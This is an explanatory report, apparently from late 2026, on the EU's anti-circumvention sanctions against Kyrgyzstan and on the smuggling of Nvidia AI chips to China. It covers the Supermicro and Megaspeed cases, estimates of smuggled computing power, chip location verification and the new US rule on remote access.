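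Some companies have changed their behaviour to get off the EU's lists. In its April package, the EU removed five financial firms that had closed loopholes and ended the transactions it objected to. On 25 November it delisted another organisation that had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026)). However, these companies' Russian customers may simply have switched to other firms.

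### Do transit countries owe the coalition anything?

Kyrgyzstan's government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' sanctions. Its foreign ministry responded to the April ban by saying that the country acts strictly within its own laws and international obligations, and it objected to unilateral measures against third countries. The ministry also complained that the EU had ignored the documents Kyrgyzstan supplied about its enforcement, as 24.KG's *EU sanctions against Kyrgyzstan* reports.

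The legal part of this reply is strong. Russia can veto any general UN embargo against itself, and Kyrgyzstan never agreed to the coalition's controls. The EU took a similar position when the United States threatened European firms over Iran. "We are not asking Kyrgyzstan to accept our sanctions," O'Sullivan said in Bishkek. He asked it only to stop letting traders use its territory to evade them. The EU has no duty to sell machine tools to Kyrgyzstan, so the ban is easier to defend than a penalty on a foreign bank for a payment that is legal where the bank operates.

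O'Sullivan also argued that stopping the re-exports would cost Kyrgyzstan nothing, because the goods were neither made nor used there. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov thought the country was acting in its own interests and that the benefits justified the risk, according to RTVI's *«Это не верность России»*. Those benefits probably include more than traders' profits. President Sadyr Japarov flew to Moscow the day after the EU adopted the ban, and soon after publicly thanked Vladimir Putin for five years of support (bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*).

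## How many AI chips have been smuggled to China, and by what routes?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the largest known cases ran through companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate, puts the smuggled computing power at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The true figure could easily be half or double the estimate, because most of the evidence is allegations and nobody knows how many shipments went unnoticed.

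### What the rules barred

Since October 2022 exporters have needed an American licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or servers containing them, to China, and BIS has refused it by default. BIS tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips Chinese buyers want, developed a weaker model for them, the H20, but BIS restricted that too in April 2025. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then limited imports of the chip. In December 2025 the US government loosened its controls further, agreeing to license some sales of the stronger H200 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

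Until November 2026, local companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand generally faced no such requirement, so a smuggler needed only a company in the region that looked like a genuine customer. BIS then extended the requirement to all three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their purchases, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

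### A small case with a guilty plea

Alan Hao Hsu, who lived near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. The company had been inactive for ten years until October 2024, when it began ordering chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Its address was a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million of Hao Global's funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China.

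The first shipment was worth $10.8 million. Hsu flew to North Carolina to inspect the chips, described them on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers" and sent them to Singapore in November 2024. From there they went to Hong Kong without a licence.

Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. Prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI counts that portion as 1,776 chips. Officers stopped much of the rest, including a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

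Prosecutors have also charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. In November 2026 the US government said it had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling.

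### The Supermicro servers

The largest case concerns servers that Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer, builds with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged route. The defendants told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went to Supermicro's premises in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. False documents persuaded Supermicro's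 compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure people often misreport as the amount smuggled. The indictment alleges that "most" of the servers ended up in China, but it gives a value only for those sent there between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million.

The defendants also filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers before Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Sun and another broker later set out some of these dummies for an inspector from the US Commerce Department. Security cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers so they could move them to the dummies.

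Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court had set his trial for 2 November. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

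The evidence about who received the servers is weaker. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba said it had no business ties with OBON or Supermicro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

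### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 chips in those imports, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment containing about 86,000 chips.

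The difference of 50,000 chips is the main public evidence against the company, but it doesn't show where the chips went. They could have been in storage or on their way to another data centre, and some could have gone to a buyer outside China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

The investigation has taken about two years. The dates below come mainly from Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, and from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

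| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales |
| June 2025 | American and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed, and Nvidia stops selling to it |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal case |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

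BIS acted 17 months after Nvidia did. The delay may have had little to do with the strength of the evidence, because BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, the government had also held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

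To list a company, the government need only judge that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. The authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which says it obeys American export controls. One of the six other companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian units. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba calls its inclusion a mistake.

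Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and BIS left out the designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate extraterritorial rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so Megaspeed needs a licence anyway, which BIS will presumably refuse now that the company is listed. The second argument seems stronger for the most advanced chips, but the missing designation could matter for weaker ones.

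Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, an offence under its own law. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The Home Affairs Ministry said prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge one former executive over the declarations, partly because the United States and other countries had supplied limited information. It also accused Supermicro of limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

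### Dies for Huawei and small consignments

Huawei, a Chinese electronics company on the Entity List since 2019, got some of the dies for its own Ascend AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of Nvidia's processors. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a front company can order one without revealing that Huawei will use it. TSMC told the US government in October 2024 that a breach might have occurred. By June 2025 it was under investigation, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An investigation doesn't prove that TSMC knew who its customer was.

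CNAS counts these dies separately from smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases doesn't include them. The smuggling figures therefore understate China's total gain from evading the controls.

Other smugglers work on a smaller scale, using shell companies to buy chips from resellers and ship them labelled as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 3% of the value of what Supermicro's alleged smugglers sent in a few weeks.

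The evidence for the main cases varies widely:

| Case | Amount at issue | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | About $50 million worth delivered | Guilty pleas by the owner and the company |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion worth sold to Company-1, at least $510 million worth sent to China | One guilty plea, one denial and one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | No charges announced |
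| TSMC's dies | Part of Huawei's supply of AI chips | An investigation |

### What smugglers earn

Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China are roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, equipment worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, a broker known as Mike sold equipment worth $180 million for $230 million.

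These margins imply that smugglers can lose many shipments and still make money. If a trader pays the manufacturer's price and has no fines or transport costs, the first deal breaks even at a 51% chance of seizure and the second at 22%. Transport costs and middlemen's shares lower the real thresholds.

CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. The comparison shows how lucrative smuggling is, but not what a larger enforcement budget would achieve.

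Chinese buyers had good reason to pay the mark-up. CNAS could identify the hardware used for 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. The controls also raise buyers' costs through the mark-up, since a buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money.

### Estimating the total from known cases

Smuggled chips travel under false descriptions, so researchers have to start from known cases and guess how many they are missing, whereas economists who study Russia's imports can add up customs records.

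Epoch AI first listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists said that chips had gone missing or been sent to China. It left out shipments that officers were known to have stopped. The listed cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents after adjusting for speed. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, for example, counts as about two and a half H100s.

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the total, so Epoch AI discounted each separately. For Supermicro, it assumed that servers worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion reached China. It then assumed that about 80% of what was reported was accurate, with a plausible range of 61% to 94%, and divided the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that had come to light.

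The calculation below follows the same steps, using one middle value for each. It counts three-quarters of the Supermicro equipment, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the smaller cases.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Alleged in the 12 cases | 282,000 |
| After discounting Supermicro and Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| Multiplied by 80% for accuracy | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | 612,000 |

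Epoch AI instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median was about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is a guess based partly on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch considered drug smuggling a poorer comparison, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can use the financial records to uncover earlier sales. That is a sensible reason to assume a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

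Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for this number. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy mainly affects the lower end of the estimate. Suppose investigators had confirmed that exactly 130,000 H100-equivalents reached China, an invented figure:

| Detection rate | Implied total |
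|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

The first and last rows use the same evidence, but their totals differ by a factor of eight. New indictments may not settle which total is right because, like arrests in the COCOM years, they could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

### Estimating the total from the resale market

Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States controls, so dealers advertise them openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found a similar number. Epoch AI used such reports for a second estimate, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold.

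The estimate for 2024 assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, gives around 118,000 chips. A few very large dealers would push the total higher.

Epoch AI widened its range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China in those months, including $400 million through one company.

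Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using an advertised seller. Epoch AI assumed that 82% of the chips went through intermediaries and scaled up the estimate to account for the rest, which would raise the 118,000 chips above to 144,000. It made this assumption partly because every diversion case known so far involved an intermediary. But journalists are less likely to discover a scheme that a company runs for itself, so the known cases may be unrepresentative.

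This method produced a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so both methods should give the same total. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on specific cases. The combined median is about 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

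The result is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure had less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a draw of 400,000 from one with a draw of 2 million from the other gives a value well above either median, and enough such pairs raise the combined median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a low draw from one method often offsets a high draw from the other. This is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. The methods share five cases and rely on many of the same newspaper reports, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

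The smuggled share of China's computing power depends on how much China imported legally or produced itself. Epoch AI describes nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of that supply, which implies that the supply was about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of the total at the low end of the interval for smuggled chips, just over a third at the median and 57% at the high end. These figures exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

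### Earlier estimates

CNAS published the first detailed estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy from resellers. In the second, cloud companies set up as fronts order directly from manufacturers. Allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed that later became public resemble the second route.

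CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a median of 10%. The median is well below Epoch AI's estimate of one-third, but the CNAS estimate covers one year rather than two, and smuggling seems to have grown considerably in 2025.

As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for individual cards about 400. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they haven't yet obtained, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

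Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The medians compare as follows:

| H100-equivalents | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two studies to get the earlier total of 452,000, which isn't exactly the sum of their medians because the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI's own total is 47% higher than that in computing power but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes people smuggled fewer old A100s in 2024 and more B200s and B300s in 2025. The Supermicro indictment and reports from Chinese dealers support the assumption about 2025.

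The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the resale market. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates contain much of the same error.

### Contracts with Chinese universities

C4ADS examined Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Many were hidden inside larger orders for other equipment, and the sellers were often regional companies that Nvidia had not authorised.

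C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports, for example, that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to manage communications. It also reports that Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s (a version of the A100) and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet chosen a supplier.

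Unlike most of the evidence on smuggling, these records name real buyers, but they can't show when each chip entered China. The A100 has been restricted only since October 2022, so a reseller could be selling stock that arrived legally before then. The quantities are also tiny compared with the estimates above. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly over about six months. Large private buyers also don't have to publish their contracts.

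### Nvidia's denials

In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then newspapers had been reporting on the smuggling for more than a year, federal agents had arrested Hsu, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Huang under oath about the remark. He said it had been truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led the company to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. His answer covered only Megaspeed, while the original remark was about Nvidia's chips in general.

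Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had not broken the law and had found no proof against Megaspeed, although it was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after some inspections of shipments were blocked.

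Huang blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer". This fairly describes the Supermicro case, where another company built the servers and a third bought them. It also means that Nvidia's failure to find diversion was never strong evidence that there was none. Even an inspection may not reveal diversion. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed.

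## Can an exporter know where its chips are and who uses them?

An exporter can find out which country its chips are in if the owner keeps them switched on and connected. Finding out who uses them is harder, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over a network without moving it. For years American officials policed shipments but mostly did not regulate rentals. On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule relies heavily on what those data centres tell their suppliers, and a company that spreads its work over several unconnected providers may stay under the limit at each one.

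### Sending an inspector

BIS inspects buyers through end-use checks, which it may make both before it grants a licence and after delivery. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates do much of this work, and in recent years BIS has had about a dozen of them worldwide. Congress gave the entire agency $191 million for fiscal year 2024. The US Senate found that BIS was badly short of resources and relied on chipmakers to comply voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

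The host government has to allow the inspection. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on a list of unverified buyers if its government blocks an inspection for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Because the company is penalized for its government's refusal, it has a reason to lobby for the inspection.

A small team can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a few serial numbers. Suppose a data centre should contain 10,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. If officers look for 30 chips picked at random from the delivery records, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This estimate doesn't hold if the owner has time to prepare. An inspector who only reads labels can't detect dummy servers with genuine labels, as in the Supermicro case. Making each server perform a calculation that only the genuine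 chip can do would expose the dummies immediately, and inspectors can run this test remotely.

### Timing a chip's reply

Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Each holds a secret key and uses it to sign a random number sent by a computer. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that this can also reveal a chip's location if a "landmark" server at a known place sends the number and measures how long the signed reply takes.

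Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must have come from within 100 × t kilometres. Suppose a landmark server is in Singapore and a chip is supposed to be across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If the chip's reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

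Smugglers can delay a chip's reply to make it look farther from the server than it is, but they can't make it look nearer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. A slow connection also makes an honest owner's chip look farther away. If a chip in Johor takes 25 milliseconds to answer because the network is congested, then as far as the exporter can tell, it could be anywhere within 2,500 kilometres of the server, an area that includes part of southern China. More servers nearby would help narrow the area, since each one sets its own limit and the chip has to be inside all of them.

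The method is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, and supporters of a tracking law have asked only to know which country a chip is in. It works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply arrived in little more than a millisecond, including the time the chip needs to sign it.

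The method also fails if someone can copy the secret key out of the chip, because a computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A more ordinary problem is that a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in storage, on a private network with no outside connection, or in China. Suppose 100,000 chips are monitored and 2% are normally offline for innocent reasons. If smugglers take another 500, the number of chips not responding rises from 2,000 to 2,500, and officials still have to find out which ones were smuggled. Location checks would therefore mainly help inspectors decide where to go first.

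Congressman Bill Foster wanted to deal with silent and stolen chips by preventing chips from starting without the proper export licence. This would be much harder to build than a location check, and a fault could shut down a legitimate customer's data centre.

### From optional software to a requirement

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster was among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the inventory. It doesn't prescribe the timing method.

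The act had not become law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances looked good. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, and the White House could lobby for changes.

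Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that by late 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would make its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. BIS will be able to use the results in audits, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

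Tracking chips now looks feasible. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft. But in both cases the operator wanted the system to work. No public trial has tested it against an owner who has physical possession of the chips, several months to work on them and a lot of money to gain.

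Coverage is also limited. Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply. The requirement seems not to cover buyers such as Hao Global, which wasn't a cloud provider.

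### Renting instead of importing

Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, and the user of a chip in Johor may be anywhere. Chinese companies could generally rent such chips without breaking American rules, at least as BIS explained them. BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

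In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether this covered chips that the entity would only rent. Meanwhile Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the world's ten largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served customers in China. It suggests that some chips were also sent on to China, but argues that there was little reason to take that risk when renting seemed to be legal.

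The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* summarises these forecasts from a Nikkei Asia report but doesn't give the method behind them. They were made before the new rule could have any effect. If the 2026 forecast is about right, and smuggled chips make up a third of the remaining capacity, as Epoch AI's median implies, renting and smuggling each supply about a quarter of the total. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figure covers chips acquired in 2024 and 2025.

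Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

### The rule of 19 November

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to act. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, and set a public comment deadline of 19 January 2027.

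Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 5,000 chips, and some of its customers are Chinese. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those that American companies run, so it doesn't affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

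The seller can't avoid needing a licence by not asking who will use the chips. It must obtain details of the checks that the data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. The rule covers the data centre's customers and even those customers' business partners, whereas an end-use statement under the Wassenaar Arrangement's model can stop at the distributor. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese company, if the seller has reason to know about it.

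The limit applies to "linked data centers" together. These are sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between linked buildings.

The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese company has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips and signs one a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer inside Japan, and the company would need its own licence. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each application individually, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule contains no criteria for these decisions and no provision for a data centre that applies but gets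 no licence within the 90 days.

The only exception is for computing power that a customer uses solely to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The supplier has to report the arrangement. Nobody outside the data centre can easily tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a chatbot, so the exception depends on the customer being honest or the supplier monitoring what its customers run.

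The same rule introduced the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To use the exemption for American-owned recipients, the supplier must report the parties, products, quantities and total processing performance (TPP) to BIS each month. The Commerce Department could also respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

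The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms, although traders there have supplied Russia with coalition goods. Most advanced chips for the Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve applications, and none is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies. Holland & Knight calls the rule a new requirement, while Legal 500 says it preserves the favourable treatment the Emirates received in July 2026. An approved Emirati company would still need a licence to supply Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP.

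The rule also requires a chip factory to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved or authorised their designer. This should make it harder for a front company to order dies as Huawei's suppliers apparently did at TSMC. BIS also claims in the rule that its 2023 wording already covered a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice.

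WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. The bill hasn't become law. Another bill attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions on remote access, and Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorise the rule. Until Congress acts, a data centre operator that loses Chinese business could challenge the rule in court.

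### What the new rule replaced

The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 and said in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips, and embargoed countries could expect refusals. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allocation for every other country as 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. The repeal also removed the restrictions that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed on exporting the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers that a model learns in training.

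The two rules require different information. To enforce a national limit, officials have to count the chips that enter a country, which they can partly do from export records. The new rule lets most countries buy as many chips as they like, but officials have to find out who uses them, and only the data centres' operators know that. The new rule is less of a burden on countries with no Chinese customers, but it makes lies harder to detect.

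### How much computing the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s and stay below the limit of 12 million TPP. With Nvidia's newer B300, the limit comes at 223 chips.

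Training never uses a chip's full speed. Assume that a company rents 750 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and achieves 40% of the maximum:

750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The rented chips would do about a ninth of that in 90 days and would need more than two years to do all of it. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the pace, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, though its TPP is the same for both.

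This is too little for the largest models, but enough to be useful. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million H800 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would need about five months to train the same model. A company could also use them to test ideas before a large training run, or to serve a finished model to customers. The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit, though the new limit applies to what a data centre provides to Chinese companies, not what it buys.

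The examples below show how the threshold and BIS's reading of the 2023 control work together. Each is an invented data centre in Japan, where advanced chips don't otherwise need a licence. The Chinese customers' share is in H100s.

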